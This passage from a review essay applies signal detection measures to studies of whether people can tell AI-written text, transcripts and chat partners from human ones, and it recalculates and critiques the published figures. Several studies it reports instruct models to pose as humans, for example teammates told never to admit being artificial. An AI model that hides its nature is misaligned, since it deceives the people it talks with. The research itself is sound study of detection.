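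The mean d' was 0.40 overall, as given earlier, but 0.54 for general news and 0.21 for science. Computed from the hit rate of 53% and the false alarm rate of 39%, c is about +0.10. The response bias of the original sample may have been slightly different, because Chein and colleagues removed seven people who had pressed the same button on more than 90% of the trials.

Participants' d' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.56. With 48 texts of each kind, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.26, so most of the variation reflects real differences in skill. Everyone in the top tenth had a d' above 1. Scores on a short test of abstract reasoning predicted d' well, but empathy did not predict it.

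Heavy users of smartphones and social media mistook more AI texts for human ones. Chein and colleagues suggest that exposure to a mixture of human and AI content makes AI text seem more human. But the heavy users' d' was not reliably lower (p = 0.083), and they may have missed more AI texts because they were more inclined to answer "human" to everything. Analyzing each participant's criterion would help separate these explanations.

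### A thesis on psychology abstracts

*Can Psychology Students and Researchers Distinguish between an AI-generated and a Human-authored...* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, is one of the few early studies built around signal detection theory. Fifty-six psychology students and researchers each read five published abstracts and five that ChatGPT had written from details of a study's methods and results. They rated each abstract on a 12-point scale from complete confidence in "AI" to complete confidence in "human", with no neutral option.

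| | Answered "AI" | Answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| AI abstracts | 157 | 174 |
| Human abstracts | 143 | 189 |

The hit rate was 47.4% and the false alarm rate was 43.1%. The thesis reports a mean d' of 0.11 and a mean c of +0.12, and the pooled counts give the same values. The thesis describes the positive c as a lean towards "AI", but participants answered "human" more often than "AI" (363 times versus 300).

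The answers in the table add up to 663, but 56 people reading ten abstracts each would give 560. The published range for c, 0.39 to 2.55, also cannot be right, because the mean of 0.12 lies outside it. That range fits β, another measure of bias, for which 1 is neutral.

The thesis also reports that researchers who had finished their postgraduate training did worse than students, with a mean d' of −0.10 against 0.18 and 0.19 for the two student groups. The test's degrees of freedom correspond to 560 independent values of d', but there were only 56 participants, each with one d'. With 56 values, the same effect size gives an F of about 0.6, which is far from statistically significant.

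Ten abstracts per person are also too few to identify skilled individuals. The participants' d' scores ranged from −2.06 to 2.06, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If everyone had guessed at random, the standard deviation would still have been about 0.76 after the log-linear correction. The highest observed score corresponds to five hits and one false alarm after that correction, and among 56 people, one or two such results are likely by chance. The wide spread in this thesis is therefore much weaker evidence of individual differences than the narrower spread in Chein and colleagues' data.

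### Larger and more varied collections

The task can be unusually easy or hard for a particular kind of text. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) covered ten genres with 500 texts, half of them AI-generated. After quality checks, the study had 7,943 judgments from 214 participants, about 37 per person and 16 per text. Participants were right about 59% of the time and had a slight tendency to answer "human". That accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.46, and a slight bias toward either answer would barely change the estimate.

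Structured and factual formats were easier to identify than more complex genres, and accuracy also depended on which LLM had written the text. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect from practice of only 0.1% to 0.2%, which they consider negligible. Their participants associated monotony and a lack of coherence with AI, but choosing these descriptors to justify an answer did little to improve accuracy.

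Images can make the task much easier. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) recruited 765 people in the United States, India and Singapore, plus 20 students, to judge online posts. Each person saw 30 posts from a pool of 8,925 that included news, social media posts and phishing messages. The AI text came from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the AI images came mainly from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Participants rated how likely each post was to be AI-generated, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate d' and a measure of bias.

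| Material | Published d' | Percent correct for an unbiased rater on a balanced set (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, text only | 0.87 | 67% |
| Average over all types of post | 1.64 | 79% |
| Social media posts with text and visuals | 2.83 | 92% |

Shen and colleagues describe the average of 1.64 as "slightly better than random guessing", which greatly understates it. Participants often justified an "AI" answer by pointing to a mismatch between the words and the picture, a clue that is absent from text-only posts. The value of 2.83 therefore doesn't measure how well people recognise AI prose. Even the text-only value is about twice Chein and colleagues' average, but the two studies used different texts and response scales, so this doesn't show that Shen's participants were more skilled.

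Among these studies, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports the highest accuracy for plain text. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios posed moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, and others had no moral stakes. Another 153 participants read the answers with their justifications and earned five cents for each author they identified correctly.

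Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% when they came from davinci-003. For unbiased raters judging a balanced set, these scores correspond to d' values of 0.72 and 1.11. The more advanced model was, if anything, easier to recognise. Garcia and colleagues found that length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced what participants believed about the author. These cues may have been more useful here than in the dating and job profiles, because the human authors had typed their justifications as part of an experiment. The result is a clear exception to the claim that people always perform at chance, but both models are now several generations old.

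### Answers that allow for AI editing

Many people now use an LLM to edit their own writing, so some researchers have added LLM-edited texts and an answer option for them. Percent correct is particularly hard to interpret in these studies because the chance level depends on the number of options and some mistakes are much larger than others.

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers with a background in machine learning judged abstracts from their own field. Each was a paper's original abstract, a version of it edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta), or a new abstract that the same model wrote from the full paper. All the papers predate ChatGPT's release. In the half of the experiment that concealed authorship, 33 participants made 98 judgments.

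| True source | Answered "human" | Answered "human, edited by LLM" | Answered "LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Human, edited by LLM | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| LLM | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Participants chose the right option 35 times out of 98, or 36%, where random choice would give 33%. They called an abstract fully LLM-generated only ten times. One participant attributed an LLM's abstract to "a well educated researcher". Others saw signs of AI in human abstracts that lacked results, used needlessly complicated phrases or seemed to come from a non-native speaker.

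Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms...*, had raters choose among five categories. They took the introductions of 30 articles on healthcare simulation and had GPT-4o produce four more versions of each: a light edit, a heavy edit, a text based on bullet points from the original, and a text based on the title alone. Five educators and researchers in the field each judged one version of every introduction, which gave 30 judgments per category. Overall accuracy was 19%, which the researchers call indistinguishable from chance (20% with five options).

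The raters called 13 of the 30 human introductions fully AI-generated, but only 3 of the 30 that GPT-4o had written from a title. They called 10 of the GPT-4o introductions fully human, but only 5 of the human ones. The remaining answers fell into the three mixed categories.

Calculating d' from either study requires deciding whether a mixed answer counts as "AI". The next table shows the results for both choices and compares only fully human and fully AI texts. All values are computed from the published counts.

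| Study | What counts as an "AI" answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | Fully AI only | 9% | 9% | −0.02 | +1.33 |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Any AI involvement | 39% | 56% | −0.43 | +0.06 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Fully AI only | 10% | 43% | −1.11 | +0.72 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Any AI involvement | 67% | 83% | −0.54 | −0.70 |

The value of c depends heavily on the cutoff. Akpinar's readers lean extremely towards "human" under the first rule and barely at all under the second. Cheng's raters lean strongly towards "human" under one rule and equally strongly towards "AI" under the other. Whether people appear suspicious or trusting therefore depends on whether the question is about full AI authorship or any use of AI.

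The evidence that Akpinar's readers had negative sensitivity is weak, because the 95% confidence interval around −0.43 runs from about −1.0 to +0.2 and so includes zero. Cheng's data provide stronger evidence. If "human", "mixed" and "AI" are treated as a three-point scale, the AUC is 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A rank test that treats the judgments as independent gives a p-value of about 0.007. But there were only five raters, so one or two people with a firm but mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like could account for much of this result. It is better described as a reversal among these five raters than as chance performance, and it is not a good basis for expecting the same from other readers.

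### Therapy transcripts and a misleading chance level

The most detailed published signal detection figures in this group come from addiction medicine. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) studied motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. They started with 96 written conversations about alcohol or tobacco in which an addiction psychiatrist had written the therapist's lines. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B, then each wrote replacements for the therapist's lines after the opening turns, while the client's lines stayed the same.

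Two other addiction psychiatrists judged all 288 transcripts in random order. They knew in advance to expect an AI therapist in two thirds of them.

| Therapist | Share called "AI" | Published d' | Published c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.3% | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Human psychiatrist | 50.5% | | |

Jha and colleagues report that the psychiatrists' overall accuracy was 56%. The psychiatrists also answered "AI" 56% of the time, and someone who gave that share of "AI" answers at random would get 52% right. Their accuracy was slightly higher than this, as one would expect from a d' of about 0.2. Jha and colleagues describe it as below "the chance accuracy of 0.67", but 67% is the score of someone who answers "AI" to every transcript. Someone who tossed a fair coin would get 50%.

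Always answering "AI" is also quite hard to beat on such a set. A rater without bias would need a d' of 0.86 to match its 67%. A rater with a d' of about 0.2 would get the most answers right by answering "AI" almost every time, which corresponds to a c of about −3.3. The psychiatrists' c was only about −0.1. They scored below 67% because they tried to tell the transcripts apart instead of defaulting to "AI", so the comparison with 67% doesn't measure their sensitivity.

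The models share one false alarm rate, so the two values of c are compatible with a single criterion. The psychiatrists' criterion was at −0.01 relative to the average human transcript, so they answered "AI" whenever a transcript seemed more AI-like than a typical human one.

Jha and colleagues conclude that the LLM responses are almost indistinguishable from human ones because both values of d' are below 1. This is a lenient standard, since an unbiased rater with a d' of 1 would get 69% of a balanced set right. The psychiatrists' values are far lower, and the study's regression showed no significant difference between human and AI transcripts (p = 0.20 for Gemini and 0.06 for Gemma). Converted approximately to the d' scale, the confidence intervals run from −0.1 to 0.4 for Gemini and from 0.0 to 0.5 for Gemma. The data are therefore compatible with no sensitivity, but also with the modest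 sensitivity that Chein and colleagues found.

Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. Each client's words appeared in three transcripts, so a psychiatrist who remembered an earlier version could compare the therapists' replies, which should have made the task easier than judging unrelated texts. There were also only two raters, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.11). Finding out whether their sensitivity is typical would require more raters, since more transcripts would only improve the estimates for these two.

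### Which way raters lean

The next table gives the results for texts that were either human-written or AI-generated and omits the studies of edited texts. An asterisk marks a value computed from published rates, counts or accuracy. The other values are the researchers' own. A dash marks a value that cannot be derived from the figures discussed here.

| Study | AI model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
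|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, ordinary AI profiles | Early GPT models | 48%* | 48%* | 0.00* | +0.04* |
| Jakesch and colleagues, selected AI profiles | Early GPT models | 34%* | 48%* | −0.36* | +0.22* |
| Chein and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | 53% | 39%* | 0.40 | +0.10* |
| Adelaide thesis | ChatGPT | 47%* | 43%* | 0.11 | +0.12 |
| Shen and colleagues, text-only social posts | ChatGPT, Gemini | — | — | 0.87 | positive |
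| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Several LLMs | — | — | 0.46* | slightly positive |
| Hack and colleagues | Three models from 2026 | 49% | 38%* | 0.30* | +0.17* |
| Jha and colleagues, Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 51% | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Jha and colleagues, Gemma | Gemma 3 27B | 60% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.14 |

Most of these raters have a slight bias towards answering "human". On a balanced set, a c of +0.1 or +0.2 doesn't lower an unskilled rater's accuracy, and it lowers a moderately skilled rater's by less than half a percentage point. Low sensitivity, much more than bias, explains why scores in this design are so close to 50%.

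Only the two psychiatrists leaned towards "AI", as one would expect, since they knew that most of the texts were AI-generated. The mix of texts matters less if raters don't know it. In the urology study, three quarters of the abstracts were AI-generated, yet the urologists leaned towards "human".

These figures provide little evidence that raters have become more suspicious since 2023. The false alarm rate was 48% for Jakesch's profiles, 39% for Chein's news items, 43% for the psychology abstracts and 38% for the urology abstracts in 2026. If anything it has fallen, but the comparison is weak because a false alarm rate depends on the human texts as well as on the rater's criterion. Raters will label formulaic human writing "AI" more often than lively writing even if they are equally suspicious of both. A proper test would show the same human texts to new groups of raters each year, with the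 same instructions.

Suspicion of partial AI use may be different. Akpinar and colleagues describe a "baseline suspicion of LLM involvement" among their readers, who suspected it in 18 of the 32 human abstracts. Part of their evidence comes from ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all likely") to 4 ("extremely likely"). They report that all three kinds of abstract scored significantly above the neutral midpoint, with estimates of 1.63 for human, 1.79 for edited and 1.30 for LLM-generated abstracts. If these are averages on the 0-to-4 scale, they are below its midpoint of 2. They are almost certainly not distances above the midpoint, because the confidence ratings, reported in the same form and on a similar scale, would then exceed the maximum.

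The choices among the three options don't show excessive suspicion overall either. Participants suspected some LLM involvement in 54% of the abstracts, while the true figure was 67%, but they couldn't tell which abstracts to suspect. Older studies with only two answer options can't show whether this kind of suspicion has increased, because their raters had no way to express it.

### Two reviews and the verdict of "chance"

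Reviews of this literature tend to conclude that people cannot recognise AI content. *As good as chance* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering audio, images, video and text. The 15 results for text had a pooled accuracy of 52.0% (95% confidence interval 37.4% to 65.9%).

The interval includes 50%, but accuracy could also be well above or below that. For unbiased raters and balanced sets, the interval corresponds to a d' between about −0.6 and +0.8. It would include the null result of Jakesch and colleagues, the moderate sensitivity in the TURING data and the below-chance score for the selected profiles. The interval is probably wide because the studies differ greatly, since a literature of this size is unlikely to have too few participants. A single average of such different tasks is not very informative about any of them.

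Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64 across all media, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79. They interpret it as a 39% chance of detecting a fake, which they call worse than chance. The 39% is 0.64 divided by 1.64, the usual conversion from odds to probability, which works for the odds of a single event but not for a ratio between two odds. The abstract does not define what the ratio compares, and the possible readings differ a good deal.

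If the ratio compares the odds of a correct answer on fakes with those on real items, it measures bias. For example, raters who correctly identify 50% of the fakes and 61% of the real items have odds of 1.00 and 1.56, a ratio of 0.64. Their average accuracy is 55.5%, which happens to match the pooled accuracy that Diel and colleagues report for all media. Their d' would be 0.28 and their c +0.14, so they would discriminate slightly better than chance while tending to answer "real".

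If the ratio instead compares the odds of calling a fake "fake" with the odds of calling a real item "fake", it measures discrimination. A value below 1 would then mean that raters call real items "fake" more often than they call fakes "fake". That is hard to reconcile with a pooled accuracy above 50%, unless the odds ratios come from a rather different set of studies or the studies had very unequal numbers of real and fake items.

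A third possibility is that 0.64 is the odds of detecting a fake, not a ratio of two odds. The hit rate would then be 39%, but a tendency to answer "real" can produce a low hit rate. With an overall accuracy of 55.5% on a balanced set, the false alarm rate would be 28%, which gives a d' of about 0.3. Only the second reading supports the claim that people are worse than chance at telling real from fake, and it fits the other published figures least well.

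Ramos found that only two of 24 text results from 2025 and 2026 had a confidence interval entirely above 50%. One came from 576 readers of Hungarian stories, who were right 66% of the time, and the other from a conversation experiment whose participants knew that their partner might be a chatbot.

Ramos calculated each interval as if the number of raters were the number of judgments, so a rater who assessed fifty texts counted no more than one who assessed a single text. The accuracy a study needs for its interval to lie above 50% therefore depends only on how many raters it had, which makes it very difficult for a study with few raters to count as a success.

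| Number of raters | Accuracy needed for an interval above 50% (computed) |
|---|---|
| 2 | impossible |
| 5 | 94% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 63 | 62% |
| 576 | 54% |

Two raters of application statements scored 97% and 99%, and five medical readers correctly judged 78% of radiology reports. With so few raters, neither result counts as reliably above chance. Ten of the 21 text studies in the review had 20 raters or fewer and so needed an accuracy of at least 72% to meet that standard. If every such group had a true accuracy of 60%, hardly any would pass, and a reader who counted the failures would wrongly conclude that none had any skill.

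Counting judgments instead of raters can overstate precision, because fifty answers from one person are not independent evidence about people in general. The multilevel models described earlier solve this problem, but most of the studies did not publish accuracy for individual raters. Treating each rater as a single coin toss avoids false precision but discards most of the information in the data.

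Counting by accuracy also combines results that measure different things. The lowest figure in the review, 28%, is a hit rate: the chance that a language instructor correctly identified a machine translation. It has no matching false alarm rate, so it may partly reflect a tendency to answer "human". A study of 63 university lecturers reported accuracy for both kinds of text, 57% for AI and 64% for human, which gives a d' of 0.53 and a c of +0.09. These lecturers were more sensitive than Chein's participants, but their average accuracy of 60.5% falls just short of the 62% they needed.

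Ramos also reports that accuracy averaged 58%, weighted by sample size, in the group of studies on application statements, academic manuscripts and essays. On balanced sets with little bias, that corresponds to a d' of about 0.40, the same as in the experiment by Chein and colleagues.

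## Studies of paired texts and live conversations

In forced-choice tasks, the rater sees an AI text and a human text together and decides which is which. This removes any bias towards answering "AI" or "human". Raters also know that exactly half the texts are AI-generated, whereas raters of single texts usually have to guess the proportion.

Raters can still be biased towards the first or second text in a pair. If the AI text comes first in half the pairs, this bias can't make an unskilled rater look skilled, but it lowers a skilled rater's score towards 50%. Researchers who record the order of the texts can correct for this with the fuller forced-choice formula given earlier.

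Conversations fit the same scheme. If an interrogator chats with a person and an LLM at once and must then say which is the person, that is a forced choice. If the interrogator chats with only one partner, the task is like judging a single text, except that the interrogator's questions helped shape the text.

### Pairs of answers about short stories

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had 3,824 people make one forced choice each. The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, in which a reader explains why a character said or did something in a short social scene involving, for example, a lie, irony or a misunderstanding. Zhao and colleagues collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, without telling the models to imitate a person, and kept only those that earned full marks so that a misreading of the story couldn't reveal the author. This left 119 pairs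 of a human and a GPT-4 answer and 120 pairs of a human and a GPT-5 answer.

Each interrogator read one story and both answers, and had to identify either the AI's answer or the human's. Four people judged every combination of pair, order and task. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as interrogators, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

| Interrogator | AI answers from | Task | Published d' | d' divided by √2 |
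|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People | GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the AI | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human | −1.11 | −0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the AI | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human | 2.01 | 1.42 |

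Zhao and colleagues counted the answer "first" as a hit when the target came first and as a false alarm when it came second, then calculated z(H) − z(F). They did not divide by √2, so their values are 41% higher than they would be on the single-text studies' scale. The last column gives the values divided by √2. On this scale, d' averages 0.87 for GPT-4's answers and 0.37 for GPT-5's. The GPT-5 average is close to the 0.40 that Chein and colleagues found for single news items by a much older ChatGPT.

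The published d' values also cannot exceed 2.56, which is what eight correct answers out of eight give after the log-linear correction. Each value is an average over pairs, and each pair had only eight judgments per task, four in each order. This limit has little effect on the human results but compresses those of GPT-5. The averages imply that people were right about 77% and 72% of the time with GPT-4's answers and about 65% and 55% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 itself was right about 90% of the time, which would normally correspond to a d' of 1.8 on the adjusted scale.

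People had no reliable bias towards either position, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the first. Its c was −0.72 when it looked for the AI and −0.37 when it looked for the human (negative values indicate a bias towards "first"). In the "find the AI" task, it answered "first" roughly three quarters of the time. GPT-5 had almost no bias in that task (c = 0.02).

Each person judged only one pair, so the study describes the average reader precisely but can't show how much readers differ. The answers are also limited to the same eight stories.

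### "Find the AI" and "find the human"

Signal detection theory predicts the same d' whether readers are asked to find the AI's answer or the human's. In both tasks, the reader judges how AI-like each answer seems, then picks the more AI-like one to find the AI or the less AI-like one to find the human, so the same ranking determines both responses. Yet people did better at finding the AI, by 0.26 with GPT-4's answers and by 0.50 with GPT-5's on the published scale.

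Some participants may have mixed up the instructions and clicked on the AI's answer when the question asked for the human's. If a fraction m of people do this, d' in the "find the human" task falls to roughly (1 − 2m) times its proper value. For GPT-4's answers the ratio of the two values is 0.81, so about 10% of people would have had to make the mistake. That is believable for online participants answering a single question. For GPT-5's answers the ratio is 0.35, which would require about a third of people to have made the mistake, and that seems far too many.

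Another possibility is that the two questions lead people to look for different things. A person looking for the AI might search for stiffness and repetition, while a person looking for the human might search for warmth or an odd turn of phrase. These searches require different knowledge, so one may work better than the other. In support of this explanation, frequent chatbot users were better than other people at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not at identifying the human answers beside them. People presumably learn the marks of AI text by using chatbots, and this knowledge is most useful when they are looking for those marks.

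People might also tend to choose the AI-written answer whichever question they are asked, perhaps because it stands out. This tendency would raise d' in one task and lower it by the same amount in the other. The average of the two values would then measure discrimination, and half the difference would measure the tendency.

| Interrogator and AI answers | Average published d' | Half the difference |
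|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, its own answers | −0.16 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5, its own answers | 2.05 | 0.04 |

This reading explains GPT-4's results, and hardly any other does. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks, and its own answers were generally longer than the human ones. If only the "find the AI" task had been used, GPT-4 would have appeared moderately able to recognise AI text, although it had almost no such ability.

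The experiment cannot show whether human judges search differently when asked to find the AI text than when asked to find the human text, or tend to pick the AI text whichever question they are asked. Either way, the wording of the question affects the score, so a forced-choice study that uses only one of the two questions may over- or understate sensitivity. In the Turing tests described below, interrogators have to find the human, which this evidence suggests is the harder task.

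### Information in the text and its use by the reader

Readers can miss evidence in a text of whether a human or an AI wrote it, as Jakesch and colleagues found with online profiles. Zhao and colleagues measured both the evidence in the texts (encoding) and the interrogators' use of it (readout).

To measure the information in the texts, they described each answer by twelve features, including its length, typing errors, density of punctuation, redundancy and conversational tone. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the differences between the two answers in each pair to predict which one a human had written. It classified 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly. As forced-choice scores, these correspond to a d' of about 3.0 and 2.0. Human judges averaged 0.87 and 0.37.

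The two sources' answers had thus become more alike, but most of the evidence distinguishing them remained, and people missed it. The comparison favors the regression, which was trained on pairs labelled by author, while each person made one judgment without feedback. With twelve features and about 120 pairs, some of the regression's accuracy may also come from quirks of this set. But GPT-5 also had no labelled pairs in its prompts, and its accuracy of about 90% nearly matched the regression's.

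Zhao and colleagues then fitted a second kind of regression to predict the interrogators' choices from the same features. They compared the two sets of weights to get a measure they call alignment. It is 1 if interrogators weigh the features exactly as the best prediction requires, 0 if their weights are unrelated to the best ones, and negative if they mistake signs of AI for signs of a human.

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than the human ones and had fewer typing errors. People relied heavily on length, which worked well. Their alignment was 0.78 when they looked for the AI and 0.70 when they looked for the human. GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length, and punctuation and typing errors were better clues. People still gave weight to length, and their alignment fell to 0.62 and 0.35. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many were applying rules of thumb suited to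 older models. They note that frequent chatbot users who were looking for the AI used the newer clues and did not rely on length in this way. The study did not follow the same people over time, so it can't show that anyone failed to update their rules.

GPT-4's alignment as an interrogator was 0.57 when it looked for the AI and −0.76 when it looked for the human, which fits its preference for the longer answer. GPT-5's was 0.92 in both tasks. Each model judged only answers from its own generation, so familiarity with its own style may explain part of GPT-5's success. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human that other...* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a test in which seven chatbots did much worse, identifying only three AI participants in 98 attempts. Without a false alarm rate, that count could reflect a strong bias towards answering "human" as easily as poor sensitivity.

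The interrogators also explained their choices, so the clues they cited could be compared with the clues that predicted those choices. With GPT-4's answers, the alignment between people's explanations and their choices was about 0.63, compared with only 0.30 for GPT-5. GPT-5's explanations listed detail, readability and an analytic tone as signs of AI, but it was more likely to judge answers with these features to be human.

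### Turing tests with one partner

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. Many modern versions use a single partner, who may be a person or a machine. Researchers usually report how often interrogators judged each kind of partner to be human. Subtracting each percentage from 100% gives the hit rate for AI partners and the false alarm rate for human ones.

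Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran such a game on a public website. Interrogators judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people in 66%. The hit rate was therefore 50.3% and the false alarm rate 34%, which gives a d' of 0.42 and a c of +0.20. In a later controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and real people 67%, for a d' of 0.34 and a c of +0.27. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed 22% of the time in both studies, for a d' of about 1.2.

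The title of the 2024 paper is stronger than these figures justify. Interrogators with no sensitivity would judge GPT-4 human as often as they judged people human, so the chance level in this design is 67%, not 50%. GPT-4's pass rate of 54% is 13 percentage points lower, which indicates a small ability to tell it from a person, about the same as in many studies of single texts. The interrogators' tendency to answer "human" raised both pass rates and happened to bring GPT-4's close to 50%, which makes it look like the result of guessing.

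### Turing tests with two partners

Turing's original version, used in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), avoids this problem. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side on a split screen, knowing that exactly one was human, and then chose which. One of the two main experiments had 126 psychology undergraduates, and the other had 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Together they played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. A later experiment with 205 people on Prolific extended the games to 15 minutes.

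Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The d' values below come from applying the simple forced-choice formula to the published percentages.

| AI partner | Game length | AI picked as the human | Interrogators correct | d' (computed) |
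|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 41% | −0.32 |
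| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 83% | 1.35 |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of 254 games, so they were right 27% of the time. Since z(0.27) is −0.61, multiplying by √2 gives a d' of −0.87. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to −0.6. A bias towards the left or right half of the screen would have brought the score closer to 50%, so it can't explain this result, and the true d' may be slightly more negative.

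The negative d' means that interrogators perceived a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human partners but misinterpreted it, more often judging the model to be the human. Reversing every answer would have made them right 73% of the time, but without feedback they could not have known to do this. Jones and Bergen concede that such a result might count as failing a strict test of indistinguishability, but argue that people also vary in how human they seem, and that a model can surpass most people at this as it might at writing poetry. On their account, interrogators compare each partner with a mental picture of how people and machines write, and a model can fit their picture of a person better than a real person does.

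The persona accounted for most of the effect. It lowered interrogators' d' for GPT-4.5 by about 1.4, nearly three times the drop in d' from GPT-4's answers to GPT-5's in the story experiment. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing...*, Bergen attributes the models' success to making mistakes as a human would. The human partners received no comparable instructions, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether people playing the same slangy introvert would have done as well. The d' of −0.87 applies to one model with one set of instructions, judged against people who were being themselves.

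The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators were trying. A model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, and random clicking could also have produced a score near 50%. Interrogators correctly identified the human 77% of the time when the other participant was ELIZA. This check isn't necessary for GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because random clicking brings d' closer to zero and cannot make it reliably negative.

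### AI partners nobody mentioned

The teamwork study *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* placed AI agents among people who, unlike interrogators in a Turing test, did not expect an AI. It put 786 participants into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion of a survival exercise, a moral dilemma about self-driving cars or an idea for a film. None, one or both of a participant's teammates were AI agents, depending on the group. The agents were instructed to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial. Participants then labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

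The hit rate was 31.7% and the false alarm rate 27.6%, for a published d' of 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). The study concludes that people could not tell AI teammates from human ones better than chance, but its other results suggest a very small ability to do so. On a seven-point scale of humanness, participants rated AI teammates 5.10 on average and human ones 5.40. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and amounts to about 0.18 standard deviations, computed from the published test. Participants' impressions therefore contained a little accurate information about which teammates were AI, although few people acted on it by answering "AI".

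The study reports a bias, β, of 1.065 and describes it as a slight tendency towards "human". But when d' is this close to zero, β stays near 1 however strongly people favor one answer. The same rates give a c of +0.54, a much stronger lean towards "human" than in any of the single-text studies that used only fully human and fully AI texts. Part of this lean comes from the 257 "Not sure" answers. The study describes excluding them, but its published rates include them in the totals, which has the same effect as counting them as "human". Without them, the hit rate is 37.7% and the false alarm rate is 33.1%, so d' is still 0.12 but c falls to +0.37.

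The study also looked for skilled individuals and found that personal d' values averaged −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.70. This is a weak test because each participant judged only two teammates. In a group with one AI, a person's corrected d' could only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35, and in the other groups each participant's two teammates were both human or both AI. The lack of correlation with AI literacy is equally uninformative, since scores this crude would reveal only a very strong relationship.

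As in the story experiment, participants overlooked a good deal of evidence. In groups with one AI agent, a statistical model that used features of the dialogue reached an AUC of 0.983 and correctly identified the AI in 95% of groups, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), had a more positive tone and scored higher on a measure of conversational language, which participants took as a sign of a human. Participants also suspected teammates who replied quickly, but the agents checked the chat only about every 25 seconds and then wrote something half the time. Across the whole sample, slow replies were the better sign of an AI.

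According to Ramos, 21 women chatted with an AI or a human experimenter in a study by Kober and colleagues (2026). Accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not. For unbiased raters and equal numbers of human and AI partners, these scores would correspond to d' values of 2.07 and 0.10.

The two percentages can't establish that a warning makes people far more perceptive. People who have no reason to suspect an AI will answer "human" almost every time. If half the partners are human, they will score about 50% even if the AI's messages struck them as rather strange. If d' was 2.07 in both conditions, a criterion of about +2.8 in the unwarned condition would reduce accuracy to 52%, with participants recognising only 4% of the AI partners. At the other extreme, the warning could have raised d' from 0.10 to 2.07 without changing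 the criterion. Separate accuracies for AI and human partners would show which account is closer to the truth.

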